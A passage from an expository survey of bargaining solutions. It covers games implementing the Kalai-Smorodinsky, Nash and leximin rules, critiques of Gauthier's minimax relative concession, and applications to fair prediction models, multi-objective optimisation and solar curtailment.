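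If player 3 wins, the others need 0.6 each, and player 3 proposes (0.6, 0.6, 0.7). If player 1 wins, the others again need at least 0.6 each. Players 1 and 2 cannot have more than 1.2 between them, so player 1 gets at most 0.6. Player 1 gets this from both (0.6, 0.6, 0.7) and (0.6, 0.6, 0.6), and so may propose the second. Player 3 gains nothing by rejecting it, because a 60% chance of taking everything is also worth 0.6. Player 3 cannot gain by outbidding player 1 either. At a bid of 0.61, player 3 would have to offer players 1 and 2 a total of 1.22, which is more than they can have, so one of them would reject.

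The auction therefore leads to a maximin agreement but does not determine which of the tied ones, and the dominated agreement is a possible result. The referee could avoid this by letting player 3 win all ties, but would need to know the utilities beforehand to know that player 3 is the one to favour.

### One game for many solutions

Miyagawa found a family of two-player games that implements any rule maximising a continuous score of the two players' relative gains, as long as the score rises when both gains rise and never ranks a mixture of two outcomes below the worse of them. Maximising the smaller relative gain gives the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, maximising the product gives Nash's solution, and maximising the sum gives relative utilitarianism. The games implement all three, along with every rule between them in Sobel's family.

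The games differ only in the score that the second stage uses. Here is how one runs, with Alice moving first and the sum as the score:

1. Alice announces a pair of relative gains that add up to at least 1.
2. George repeats her pair or announces another with the same score.
3. If George changed the pair, Alice moves next, and if he repeated it, he does. Whoever moves can quit and receive their favourite agreement with the probability that the pair assigns to them, or stay and propose an agreement.
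4. After a proposal, the other player accepts it or takes their own favourite with the probability in the pair.

Alice in effect chooses the score, and George chooses a point with that score. If she sets it at 1.05, George picks the feasible pair that is best for him, which gives him 0.70 and her 0.35. As she raises the score, George's best feasible pair moves towards plan Q, and at 23/21, or about 1.095, Q is the only feasible pair left. If she goes higher, no feasible pair remains, so George repeats her pair and quits, and she gets nothing. She therefore chooses 23/21, which leads to Q, the agreement that relative utilitarianism picks. Miyagawa assumes a frontier without straight stretches to avoid ties, so the example of Alice and George illustrates the idea but does not strictly meet the theorem's assumptions.

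Eighteen years later, *Subgame-perfect implementation of bargaining solutions* (Hagiwara 2020) identified an error in Miyagawa's theorem and constructed two other games that achieve the theorem's aim. *A Note on Implementation of Bargaining Solutions* (Samejima 2005) extended the approach to more than two players. Peitler also gives a game that implements relative utilitarianism. A referee can reach rival solutions by changing one stage of a game, so the existence of a game that implements a solution is weak evidence that the solution is the right one.

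The form of a game can still indicate which kind of bargaining leads to which solution. In Rubinstein's alternating offers, which lead to Nash's solution, patient players' proposals stay close to the final settlement, whereas in Moulin's auction the settlement depends on the threat to take everything. Serrano relates this difference to the axioms, since Nash's independence condition ignores distant outcomes while individual monotonicity refers to each player's best outcome. Spinnewijn and Spinnewyn (2014) obtain both solutions from one two-player game, in which players can revise their claims to reach a compromise or insist on them in a final offer. The game leads to Nash's solution when the rules allow no revisions and to the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution when they allow all revisions. Revising claims is also more common in real negotiations than bidding for a chance to dictate the outcome.

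### Why leximin needs a different game

Scores like Miyagawa's are continuous, and no continuous score can represent the leximin order. Leximin ranks (0.5 + δ, 0.5 + δ, 0.5 + δ) above (0.5, 0.5, 1) for every positive δ. Letting δ go to 0, a continuous score that agreed would have to rank (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) at least as high as (0.5, 0.5, 1), but leximin ranks it lower.

Goel and Krishnaswamy show why letting players bid whole vectors, with a promise to each player, does not repair Moulin's auction. In this version, the bid that ranks highest in the leximin order wins, and anyone who rejects the winner's proposal becomes dictator with the probability promised to them. In the three-player example, suppose player 2 bids (0.6, 1, 0.65) and proposes (0.6, 0.6, 0.65). Nobody can test the 1, because it is player 2's promise to player 2. Player 3 would like 0.7 and can also enter a 1 for player 3, but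 must then promise players 1 and 2 a pair of amounts that ranks above 0.6 and 0.65. Those amounts add up to more than the 1.2 that players 1 and 2 can have between them, so one of them would reject. Players 1 and 2 could easily outbid player 2's vector by promising player 3 more, but they have no reason to, since they get 0.6 either way.

Their own mechanism compares agreements two at a time. When u is compared with v, u's list contains the payoff under u of each player who prefers v, and a 1 for everyone else. v's list is built the same way, with the roles reversed. The agreement whose list ranks higher in the leximin order wins. For example, (0.6, 0.6, 0.7) beats (1, 0, 0) because its one dissatisfied player gets 0.6, while the two dissatisfied players under (1, 0, 0) get nothing.

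The leximin agreement wins every such match. If some u tied with or beat it, the players who lost by moving to u would still have at least as much as the worst-off of the gainers had before. A coin toss between the two would then give everyone affected more than the lowest amount any of them gets under the leximin agreement. The coin toss would therefore rank above the leximin agreement, which is impossible. In other matches, the vector that ranks higher in the leximin order can lose. For example, (0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5) ranks above (0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 0.1, 0.2) but loses to it. This is harmless because only the leximin agreement has to win all its matches.

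The players settle each match through a small game. In turn, they name the agreement they prefer and bid a vector of promises. The highest bidder's choice stands unless someone rejects it. A player who was promised less than 1 can reject it and become dictator with the promised probability. By promising a player 1, the bidder in effect claims that this player does not prefer the other agreement. If that player rejects, the highest bidder is expelled and the rest play again. Supporters of the weaker agreement can outbid the others only by promising someone so much that this person rejects.

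In the full mechanism, each player nominates an agreement, and a knockout bracket pairs the nominations. Play begins at the final, where the players choose which half of the bracket to continue with, and they repeat this until one nomination remains. By backward induction, this has the same result as an ordinary tournament among the nominations, so any player can secure the leximin agreement by nominating it. Every player therefore gets at least their leximin payoff, and only the leximin agreement gives everyone that much. With n players, play lasts about log n matches, but the full rules run to about n² log n rounds, compared with about n for games like Moulin's.

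Goel and Krishnaswamy's proof covers players who strictly prefer one agreement to the other, but not what indifferent players might do. In a match between (0.6, 0.6, 0.7) and (0.6, 0.6, 0.6), players 1 and 2 are indifferent. If player 3 wins the bidding with the better agreement and promises them 1 each, player 1 can reject, expel player 3 and settle on the worse agreement with player 2, leaving players 1 and 2 no worse off. Player 3 could promise them only 0.5, so that they would lose by rejecting, but player 1 can outbid that with a promise of 0.6 to player 3.

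Any match between two maximin agreements has this difficulty, because at least two players get exactly r* in both. The tournament therefore breaks the ties that Moulin's auction leaves open only if indifferent players side with those who have a preference. Under the same assumption, Moulin's auction would also settle the three-player example, since an indifferent winner would propose (0.6, 0.6, 0.7). The tournament has an advantage with four or more players, because the winner of the auction may then be one of the players competing for what is left after everyone has r*.

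### When players are unsure of each other

All these games assume that the players know each other's utilities exactly. In the auction, a winner who slightly overestimates how much a rival values the proposal may be rejected and end up with nothing. The winner can guard against this by offering a little more, but *Compromise by "multimatum"* (2026) mentions a more serious criticism by Aghion and colleagues. If a rule fails Maskin's condition, a game that implements it under exact knowledge can acquire bad equilibria as soon as the players have even slight doubts about each other's preferences. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution fails that condition, so a referee can rely on Moulin's auction only if the players are very sure of each other's preferences.

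## The argument from equal concessions

In Moulin's auction, a referee enforces rules that lead the players to the maximin agreement. The philosopher David Gauthier argued that rational people would reach that agreement without a referee, by working out how much each of them has to concede. He made this argument in *Bargaining Our Way Into Morality* (Gauthier, 1979) and expanded it in the book *Morals by Agreement* (1986).

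Gauthier wanted to derive principles of justice from self-interest. In one of his examples, several factories discharge waste into the air. Each saves money by polluting, whatever the others do, but the pollution may cost them more in total than clean disposal would. Some factories would gain much more from clean air than others, so an agreement to stop may have to include payments between them. Many schedules of payments would leave every factory better off, and the factories have to agree on one.

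### Concessions and relative gains

Gauthier measures a concession as a fraction of what a person could have gained. In the notation used for relative gains, player i's relative concession is

(a_i − u_i) / (a_i − d_i)

A player's relative concession is 0 if the player gets the ideal payoff and 1 if the player gets only the disagreement payoff. The relative concession and the relative gain add up to 1, so the player with the smallest relative gain makes the largest relative concession. Minimizing the largest relative concession is therefore the same as maximizing the smallest relative gain. Gauthier's principle of minimax relative concession is thus the maximin rule, and the smallest possible value of the largest relative concession, which he calls the minimax concession, is 1 − r*.

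| Agreement | Alice's concession | George's concession | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan P | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Plan Q | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Nash's solution | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky solution | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Plan R | 1 | 0 | 1 |

For Alice and George, the minimax concession is 6/13, or about 0.46.

### The argument step by step

1. Each person opens by claiming the ideal payoff, which is the most the others could accept.
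2. The claims conflict, so somebody has to concede. Whatever the parties agree on, somebody must concede at least the minimax concession.
3. Everyone does better with an agreement than without one, so it is rational to reach one.
4. The same policy is rational for everybody. If it were irrational for Alice to concede as much as the minimax, it would be irrational for George too, and they would never agree. That contradicts step 3, so it is rational to concede that much.
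5. Some agreement asks nobody for more than the minimax concession, and it cannot be rational to concede more than necessary.

Rational people will therefore accept an agreement that requires at most the minimax concession from them and refuse one that requires more. Only the Kalai-Smorodinsky agreement meets this condition for both Alice and George.

Step 2 is true by definition, but step 4 is less secure. People in different positions can follow the same policy and concede different amounts. "Maximise the product of gains" is also a single policy, and under it George concedes 0.50 and Alice 0.42. Step 5 has a similar gap. Somebody must concede 6/13, but it need not be George, since he concedes nothing under plan R. To conclude that each person should be ready to concede that much, Gauthier has to assume that giving up the same fraction of the possible gain is the same sacrifice for everybody,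 and that nothing else about their positions matters.

Critics suspected that this assumption came from ethics. *David Gauthier's Contractarian Moral Theory* (Uzan-Milofsky 2006) reviews the debate. Jean Hampton objected that Gauthier's talk of contracts hid "an implicit appeal to our intuitions about fairness". Gauthier replied that he defended the principle through an analysis of rational bargaining, not through moral intuitions. Gilbert Harman thought that equal concessions might just be the most noticeable solution. But what people notice depends on psychology and can differ from person to person. The students who divided poker chips and the participants who divided hens mostly settled on equal earnings rather than equal fractions.

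### Why start from the ideal?

Gauthier assumes that the bargainers know each other's utilities, so nobody can bluff. George therefore knows that Alice will not get plan P, and she knows that he knows. It is odd to measure her sacrifice from a claim to P when she cannot fool George with it and will have to withdraw it. If she and George were patient and took turns making offers, she would never claim P.

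A defender can reply that the ideal payoff measures how much the bargain could be worth to Alice, whether or not she ever asks for that much. An arbitrator could reasonably take this view, but it is a view about fairness, and Gauthier needed to derive the baseline from rational bargaining.

Large claims also favour people who have a lot to gain. Braybrooke asks in the subtitle of *The Maximum Claims of Gauthier's Bargainers* whether "the fixed social inequalities" are acceptable. When two players share a dollar and one can take at most 60 cents, equal concessions give the other player 62.5 cents. The capped player would do better to refuse to recognise the other's claim to the whole dollar, and Gauthier has to explain why that refusal is irrational.

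In *Morals by Agreement*, nobody may claim a part of the surplus that they would not help to produce. Suppose Alice and George could make 90 together, and 100 if Carol joined them. Nobody can make anything without both Alice and George. On a natural reading of the limit, Alice and George can each claim 100 and Carol only 10. Equal relative concessions then give Alice and George 47.6 each and Carol 4.8. If all three had to consent before anyone got anything, each could claim the whole 100 and they would divide it equally.

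Uzan-Milofsky doubts that self-interested people would limit their claims in this way, because they would ask for whatever their bargaining power allowed. Hampton argued that what a person can demand depends on what they could get in other coalitions. Gauthier admitted that it is hard to tell who contributed what when many people cooperate, but he expected that applying the principle in stages would deal with the problem.

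The lower end of the scale is also open to dispute. Gauthier does not simply measure gains from the outcome without cooperation, because that outcome might reflect earlier force or fraud. He also excludes threats. In a well-known example, Luke plays the piano and Matthew the trumpet, and each would like to play alone in the evenings. Matthew prefers both playing at once to silence, and Luke does not. Matthew could therefore threaten to play over the piano. That would be Luke's worst outcome, so the threat would normally win Matthew more evenings. Gauthier answers that carrying out the threat would be irrational, so nobody would believe it.

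Brian Barry's objection to this reply is the most damaging. Every theory of bargaining relies on people rejecting offers they consider inadequate, even when those offers are better than no agreement. If it is irrational to put a deal at risk, George should accept a gain of 1. But Gauthier needs George to refuse a concession of 0.50 because 0.46 would do, and that refusal also puts the deal at risk.

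Uzan-Milofsky concludes that Gauthier's bargainers already accept limits on their self-interest when they begin bargaining. They are fully informed, equally rational and equally keen to cooperate, so they have roughly equal bargaining power. The theory therefore assumes much of the impartiality it was meant to derive.

### Zeuthen's reasoning leads to Nash

In 1986 Gauthier supported his principle with an idea from the Danish economist Frederik Zeuthen, who in 1930 had compared bargainers' willingness to risk a breakdown. As Gauthier applies the idea, the person whose relative concession is smaller must concede more. But the economist John Harsanyi had shown in 1956 that Zeuthen's own reasoning leads to Nash's solution.

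Suppose Alice proposes Nash's agreement, with gains of (17.5, 35), and George proposes the Kalai-Smorodinsky agreement, with gains of (16.15, 37.69). Alice would lose 1.35 of her 17.5, or 1/13, if she accepted George's proposal. George would lose 2.69 of his 37.69, or 1/14, if he accepted hers. Each fraction is also the largest risk of breakdown that the player would run to hold out for their own proposal. Alice would risk up to 7.7% and George up to 7.1%, so George gives way.

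This happens because Nash's agreement has the larger product of gains. Let Alice's proposal give gains of (x_A, y_A) and George's (x_G, y_G). Alice's fraction is 1 − x_G/x_A and George's is 1 − y_A/y_G. Alice's is smaller exactly when

x_G × y_G > x_A × y_A

The player whose proposal has the smaller product therefore concedes. If both keep conceding, each time by just enough to make the other concede next, they reach the agreement with the largest product.

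Gauthier gets a different answer because he measures every concession from the opening claim. At Nash's agreement George has conceded half of his original claim and Alice only 42% of hers, so it seems to be her turn to concede. Zeuthen compares only the two current proposals. A bargainer deciding whether to risk a breakdown has good reason to do the same, since nobody can still get plan P or plan R. The argument in *Morals by Agreement* requires that the opening claims still matter after everyone has abandoned them.

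*Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* suggests that players who each try to minimise their relative concession might, under suitable conditions, arrive at equal concessions after repeated rounds of bargaining. The disagreement matters here because the players could do so if they kept measuring concessions from their first claims, but would arrive at Nash's solution if they measured from their latest claims, as Zeuthen's bargainers do.

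### When several agreements pass the test

With three or more people, the argument leaves the same ties as the maximin rule. In the roof problem, the minimax concession is 1/2, and nobody concedes more than that in the agreement that wastes half the builder's fee. Step 5 lets the builder object to this agreement, because nobody needs the builder's concession. But step 5 does not settle how the two builders should divide three days of work, because each can propose an agreement in which they get two full days and concede nothing.

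In 1991 Wulf Gaertner and Marlies Klemisch-Ahlert showed that for more than two people Gauthier's principle should be lexicographic, as in the leximin rule. The concession argument can support this change if applied a second time. Once the neighbours' shares are fixed, the builders still have to agree on the third day, and one of them must concede at least a quarter of their possible gain. By the reasoning of steps 4 and 5, each should be ready to concede that much, so each gets a day and a half. Gauthier accepted that the lexicographic version repaired the formal fault, but complained that, like his own principle, it ignored how the players produced what they are dividing.

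The lexicographic version can still take almost half the builder's fee to help the neighbours by a fraction of a percentage point. Gauthier would reply to the builder that any agreement requires someone to make a concession at least this large. But his argument doesn't explain why the size of a concession should matter and not its effect.

### What Gauthier gave up

Gauthier defended the principle against most of these objections, but the work of game theorists changed his mind. He heard a conference talk by Ariel Rubinstein, whose game of alternating offers leads patient players to Nash's solution. By 1993, as Uzan-Milofsky recounts, he accepted that this approach had "simply undercut" what his book said about bargaining. He still had reservations about Nash's independence axiom and about rejecting Zeuthen's principle. But he now thought that anyone defending minimax relative concession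 would have to show that it coincides with Nash's solution in the circumstances of a social contract.

Both rules give equal shares when people divide something that each of them values in proportion to the amount received and that any one of them could have in full. In *Morals by Agreement*, Gauthier had already derived an equal division for a fixed, divisible good to which every contributor is indispensable. But symmetry and Pareto optimality are enough to give equal shares in such cases, so the reasoning about concessions adds nothing. Where the rules disagree, as they do for Alice and George, Gauthier's condition for defending his principle fails.

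Gauthier later defended the principle on other grounds. Moehler (2016) reports that in 2013 Gauthier rejected the orthodox theory of rational choice as a basis for the social contract and renamed his principle "maximin proportionate gain". Moehler agrees that orthodox theory cannot justify the principle, but argues that it can still support a more limited social contract. In late essays collected in *Rational Deliberation*, Gauthier calls the orthodox theory "mistaken" and proposes to replace it with one based on Pareto optimality and cooperation. But Pareto optimality is not enough to choose between the rules, because every mixture of plans P and Q is Pareto optimal, as is every mixture of Q and R. Proportionate gain therefore also needs support from an idea about what cooperating people owe each other.

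### Two people with the same interest

Gauthier compares concessions one person at a time, so it makes no difference how many people would benefit if someone conceded more. Suppose two people split one unit and both value it linearly. The maximin rule and Nash's solution both give each person 1/2. If a third person joins who always gets the same payoff as the first, as when a second music lover moved into the shared flat, the maximin rule still gives everyone 1/2, but Nash's solution gives each member of the pair 2/3 and the other person 1/3. With m people on one side, each getting x, Nash's solution maximises x^m × (1 − x) and so gives each of them m/(m + 1), while the maximin rule still gives them 1/2.

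Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, uses an example of this kind against the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. Treutlein studies agents in distant parts of the universe who cannot communicate but may still compromise, because each one's choice is evidence about what similar agents will choose. They need a rule that all of them would hit on independently. In the example, players 1 and 2 have the same utility function and player 3 has another. Without cooperation they get 2, 2 and 1, and cooperation creates a surplus of 1. Equal relative gains lead to 2.5, 2.5 and 1.5, whereas Nash's solution leads to about 2.67, 2.67 and 1.33. (The paper gives player 3's payoff under Nash as 2.3, apparently a slip.)

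Treutlein objects that players 1 and 2 receive only half of the surplus even though there are two of them. If they had different goals, each would get a third, or two thirds between them. We can test the objection by comparing three situations.

| Situation | Rule | Each of players 1 and 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 2 is absent | Both | 1/2 (player 1 only) | 1/2 |
| All three have different goals | Both | 1/3 | 1/3 |
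| Players 1 and 2 share a goal | Maximin | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Players 1 and 2 share a goal | Nash | 2/3 | 1/3 |

When players 1 and 2 stop competing with each other, the same part of the surplus can serve them both. Nash's solution gives them the whole benefit and leaves player 3 at 1/3, while the maximin rule shares the benefit, raising everyone from 1/3 to 1/2. The maximin rule looks better if we start with only players 1 and 3 and then add player 2. Player 2 can share the part of the surplus that player 1 already gets, yet under Nash's solution player 3's share falls from 1/2 to 1/3.

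Treutlein's objection is more convincing when many people are involved. If a thousand residents want the church bells to ring and one wants quiet, equal relative gains would mean that the bells are silent half the time. Many people would think this absurd, even if the one resident has a veto. Under Nash's solution, the bells would be silent about a thousandth of the time.

Nash's solution depends on how we list the players. A couple who always want the same music get more of it if they count as two players instead of one, and more still if their baby counts as a third. The maximin rule removes the incentive to add copies of a player, but not the incentive to add players who want payoffs of their own. If two business partners bargain with an outsider as one party, they get half of a sum of money, or a quarter each. If they bargain separately, both rules give each of them a third.

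A copy also doesn't necessarily add bargaining power. Players 1 and 2 each have a veto, but either veto leads to the same breakdown, so the second veto adds nothing. The bargaining procedure can help them, however. If three players take turns making offers and everyone must accept, the pair makes two of every three offers and, when the players are patient, gets close to Nash's 2/3. If the pair had to share a single turn, they would get 1/2.

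Treutlein also thinks that fairness should reflect contributions, so that nobody gains a lot from a compromise while adding little to it. This supports giving more to a larger group if its members bring more resources, but it does not support Nash's solution in particular, which gives the pair 2/3 even if player 2 contributes nothing. Treutlein acknowledges that the anonymity axiom, which both solutions satisfy, ignores differences in contributions, and that under Nash's solution some players may do better by leaving to cooperate among themselves. Gauthier's limit on claims addresses contributions more directly, since Carol can claim only the 10 that she adds. But to apply it, an arbitrator has to know what every smaller group could produce without the others, which S and d do not specify.

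## Choosing one prediction model for several groups

A bank or public agency often has to use one prediction model for everyone, and a model that suits one group can make large errors on another. Han and colleagues treat the groups as bargainers who must agree on a model. The groups don't actually negotiate, so the maximin rule is advice to the developer, who can measure each group's errors instead of asking the groups for their utilities.

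### Errors as payoffs

| In the bargaining problem | In the choice of a model |
|---|---|
| Player | Group of people |
| Utility | Minus the model's average error on that group |
| Disagreement payoff | Minus the error of a simple baseline model |
| Ideal payoff | Minus the error of the group's own best model |
| Feasible set | All combinations of errors that the available models can produce |

Suppose the baseline, which might predict the average for everyone, has an error of 10 on some group. The error is 6 with the group's own best model and 7 with the shared model. The group's relative gain is then (10 − 7)/(10 − 6) = 3/4.

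The ideal payoff is not quite the one used so far, because a group's own best model may be one that another group would veto. This is Kalai and Rosenthal's variant, and it can matter a great deal. Suppose an extra year of experience adds $100 to pay in group A and $1,000 in group B, experience varies equally in both, and the model must use one figure for everyone. The baseline ignores experience. If s is the model's figure in hundreds of dollars and we measure squared errors, the relative gains are

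1 − (s − 1)² for A and 1 − (s − 10)²/100 for B

The two shares are equal at $182, where each group gets only 33% of its possible gain. Any figure above $200 is worse for A than ignoring experience. If we counted only the figures A would accept, B's ideal would be $200 and the answer would be $149. A would then get 76% of its possible gain, and B would get 28% of what its own best model offers. Choosing $182, as the variant does, therefore lowers A's share by 43 percentage points and raises B's by only 5. The argument for the variant is that a group's own best model shows how predictable that group is, which is what Han and colleagues want to compare.

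### No group does worse than the baseline

If the baseline is one of the available models, the maximin rule never chooses a model that is worse than the baseline for any group. The baseline gives every group a relative gain of 0, so the largest achievable minimum is at least 0.

The guarantee can fail if the baseline is a different kind of model, such as an older system that the new class of models cannot reproduce. It also applies to true average errors, which a developer has to estimate from a sample. Han and colleagues prove that the loss from estimation shrinks with the square root of the sample size, but their bound grows as the smallest possible gain shrinks. The guarantee is therefore least reliable for a group that is small or has little to gain from any model.

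The choice of baseline also needs to be justified. Han and colleagues advise against using a model that already compromises between the groups, because the possible gains would then no longer measure how predictable each group is. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* similarly warns that, under Nash's solution, bargaining from an unfair default can lead to an unfair result. An existing model that serves one group badly would be such a default.

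### Averaging models instead of drawing lots

Bargaining theory needs lotteries to make the feasible set convex, but few people would want a lottery to choose the model that assesses them. Han and colleagues show that developers don't need one when the loss, the function that scores each error, is convex, as squared error is. If a developer averages two models, the error of the averaged model on any group is no larger than the average of the two models' errors. A single model can therefore match any Pareto optimal outcome that a lottery between models produces.

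When the loss is strictly convex, the averaged model does strictly better than the lottery. If one model dominates another, meaning it is better for some group and worse for none, their average has a smaller error than the dominated model on every group, including groups where the two models have equal error. A dominated model is therefore not weakly Pareto optimal, so the maximin rule cannot choose it. Strict convexity also makes the maximin model unique, so it is the same as the leximin choice and Imai's theorem applies to it.

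The proof assumes that every group's error responds to every change in the model. This fails if we add a group C whose pay depends only on a licence that nobody in A or B holds. The model's estimate of the licence's value has no effect on A or B, whose conflict over experience still limits r* to 33%. The maximin rule allows any estimate between 18% and 182% of the true value, so C's relative gain can be anything from 33% to 100%. C is in the same position as the builder in the roof problem. Han and colleagues recognise that strict convexity can fail in this way, especially in models with more parameters than the data can determine.

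As with the builder's fee, a slight conflict would make the answer unique but no more sensible. If a few people in A held the licence but earned nothing extra for it, using its true value might lower A's relative gain by one percentage point. The only maximin model would then give C a relative gain of 33%. Using the true value and adjusting the figure for experience would raise C's gain to 100% and lower A's and B's by less than a tenth of a percentage point each.

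### Income predictions in fifty states

Han and colleagues tested the rule on the 2018 American Community Survey, predicting the logarithm of full-time workers' incomes. They divided the workers in each of the 50 states by sex or into white and non-white, and used age, education, marital status or householder status as the only feature. For each of the resulting 400 configurations, they fitted 10,001 linear models, shifting the weight step by step from one group to the other to trace the Pareto optimal models.

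Researchers have compared the maximin rule with other methods, including minimax regret, which minimizes the largest shortfall any group has relative to its own best model. Minimax regret is the equal-loss rule applied to errors.

| Configuration | Ratio of possible gains | Relative gains under minimax regret | Relative gains under the maximin rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Dakota, age | White to non-white, 0.10 | White −74%, non-white 82% | 57% each |
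| North Dakota, education | Men to women, 0.33 | Men −28%, women 58% | Equal |
| Hawaii, age | White to non-white, 3.48 | White 78%, non-white 24% | Equal |

In the first row, white workers fall short of their own best model by 174% of their possible gain and non-white workers by 18% of theirs. Because the non-white group's possible gain is about ten times as large, the two shortfalls are equal in absolute terms. This outcome is balanced under minimax regret, even though white workers would be better off with the baseline.

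If the white group's possible gain is counted as 1 unit of error and the non-white group's as 10, moving from minimax regret to the maximin rule reduces the white group's average error by 1.3 units and raises the non-white group's by 2.5. Unlike Alice's and George's utilities, these errors have a common unit, so a developer can compare them directly, and scale invariance is optional. Han and colleagues defend it on the grounds that a unit of error does not mean the same thing for groups that differ in predictability, but they also say that someone who cares more about strong monotonicity should use the egalitarian rule.

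The two groups' possible gains were often unequal in the survey. The ratio between them ranged from 0.04 to 3.48 across configurations, with a median of 0.80. The gains were nearly equal (a ratio between 0.8 and 1.25) in only 27% of cases, and in 26% one group could gain more than twice as much as the other. Most of the extreme cases came from dividing workers by race.

These figures probably overstate the problem for models used in practice, since few developers would predict income from age alone. With all four features, the ratio for race in North Dakota rose from 0.10 to 0.32, and in California the ratios were 1.22 for sex and 1.14 for race. The baseline may also contribute because it predicts one average income for everyone. A small group with an unusual average can therefore gain a lot from a model of its own, even if age is a weak predictor of income within the group.

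The experiments use only two groups at a time, so they could not produce the ties and dominated outcomes that appear with three or more. Han and colleagues recommend leximin for those cases but leave open how to compute it efficiently. For models that they cannot fit with a formula, they repeatedly increase the weight on the group with the smallest relative gain. This procedure is meant to reach the maximin value, but once that group can gain no more, it does nothing to raise the gain of a group like C.

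They also say that individual monotonicity ensures that richer classes of models benefit every group. But the axiom rules out a loss for a group only if the other groups' best models stay equally good, and a new feature will often improve them. George's better plan R lowered Alice's gain in the same way.

### Many objectives and no fallback

The players can also be goals, such as a neural network's accuracy and its speed. Binois, Picheny and colleagues (2019), in *The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution for many-objective Bayesian optimization*, consider designs that are expensive to test. With four or more objectives, almost every design is better than each of the others at something, so nearly all are Pareto optimal and an engineer has little basis for choosing. They look for a single balanced design using the efficient maximin rule, which Hougaard and Tvede introduced in 2003. It picks the Pareto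 optimal design whose smallest relative gain is largest. With four or more objectives, several Pareto optimal designs can still tie, as the divisions of the builders' three days did.

The search for this design works as follows:

1. Fit a statistical model to each objective, using the designs tested so far.
2. Draw many versions of the objectives that are consistent with these models, and find the efficient maximin design in each.
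3. Test the design that should most reduce the disagreement among these answers, then start again.

Binois and colleagues tried it on problems with four, six, eight and nine objectives.

Engineering problems usually have no breakdown of talks to define the disagreement point. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), which treats bargaining as optimisation with several objectives, notes that designers must specify this fallback and usually leave it implicit. A standard choice is the nadir, the worst value of each objective among the Pareto optimal designs. For Alice and George, this is the disagreement point. With more objectives the nadir is hard to find, and Binois, Habbal and Picheny (2021), in *A game theoretic perspective on Bayesian multi-objective optimization*, describe a shortcut that uses only the designs that are each best for one objective. The shortcut can overestimate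 or underestimate the nadir, which changes the recommended design.

The scale of each objective is also less settled than a utility scale. Choices between gambles fix a person's utility apart from its zero and unit, but an engineer could measure running time in seconds or take its logarithm, and that choice would change the solution. The 2019 paper offers a version that replaces each value with its rank. In a test with two objectives and 5,000 candidate designs, the chosen design was roughly the 1,200th best on both. Taking a logarithm does not change the ranks, but they depend on which candidates are in the pool, so adding poor designs can alter the result. *Monotonic Transformation Invariant Multi-task Learning* (Murthy, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) addresses the same problem in training one model on many tasks. It uses a different bargaining solution, which such transformations do not affect,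 and reports large improvements when the tasks' losses are badly scaled.

### Five households and three stakeholders

On sunny days, a neighbourhood's solar panels can push the voltage on the local grid above its limit, and the operator has to decide whose output to cut. *A Welfarist Perspective on Fair Generation Curtailment* (Matt, Shilov and Bolognani, 2026) simulates this for five households in the Swiss municipality of Walenstadt. The paper assumes free disposal and gives every household the same relative gain, as the equal-ratio rule does. It shows that four existing schemes are the same rule with different reference points.

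| What the scheme equalises | Fallback | Ideal |
|---|---|---|
| Share of potential output | Nothing | All the panels could produce |
| Share of potential exports | The household's own consumption | All the panels could produce |
| Amount exported | The household's own consumption | Own consumption plus a fixed allowance |
| Amount cut | Potential output minus a fixed cut | All the panels could produce |

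These schemes treat the same households quite differently, so calling a scheme a Kalai-Smorodinsky solution does little to justify it. The justification has to come from the reference points, which Matt and colleagues want operators to choose openly.

The choice of ideal also affects incentives. Suppose two households share a line that carries 10 kilowatts, and each has panels that could produce 10. If each gets the same fraction of its potential output, they get 5 each. If one household then doubles its panels, it gets 6.7 and its neighbour gets 3.3. Matt and colleagues value the rule because a household does not lose by investing, but here the neighbour loses 1.7 kilowatts from the other's investment. If each household's ideal were the most it could send down the line alone, they would still get 5 each.

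Equal shares can also be wasteful. In the simulation, the voltage at one connection reached the limit around midday and limited every household's share. Under both Nash's solution and a rule that minimised total cuts, each household's cut depended on its electrical distance from the substation. Equal shares ignore this distance, so they probably restrict some households whose exports put little strain on the grid.

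Vineis, Perelli and Tolomei (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, use the maximin formula for loan decisions that affect a bank, an applicant and a regulator. The options are to grant the loan, grant a smaller one or refuse. Their system predicts how much each party would value each option, applies several rules, including Nash's, and keeps the rule that scores best on measures such as accuracy, fairness and profit. The parties' preferences came from simple assumptions with random noise added, so the experiment does not show whether real parties would accept the results.

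A second case study has three parties (a healthcare provider, a policy maker and a parent) and only two options, treating an infant or not. If each party's disagreement payoff is its payoff from the option it likes less, every relative gain is either 0 or 1. When the parties prefer different options, the smallest relative gain is 0 under both, so the maximin rule cannot choose between them. Leximin would choose the majority's option, because it gives two parties a relative gain of 1 and the other option gives only one party that gain.
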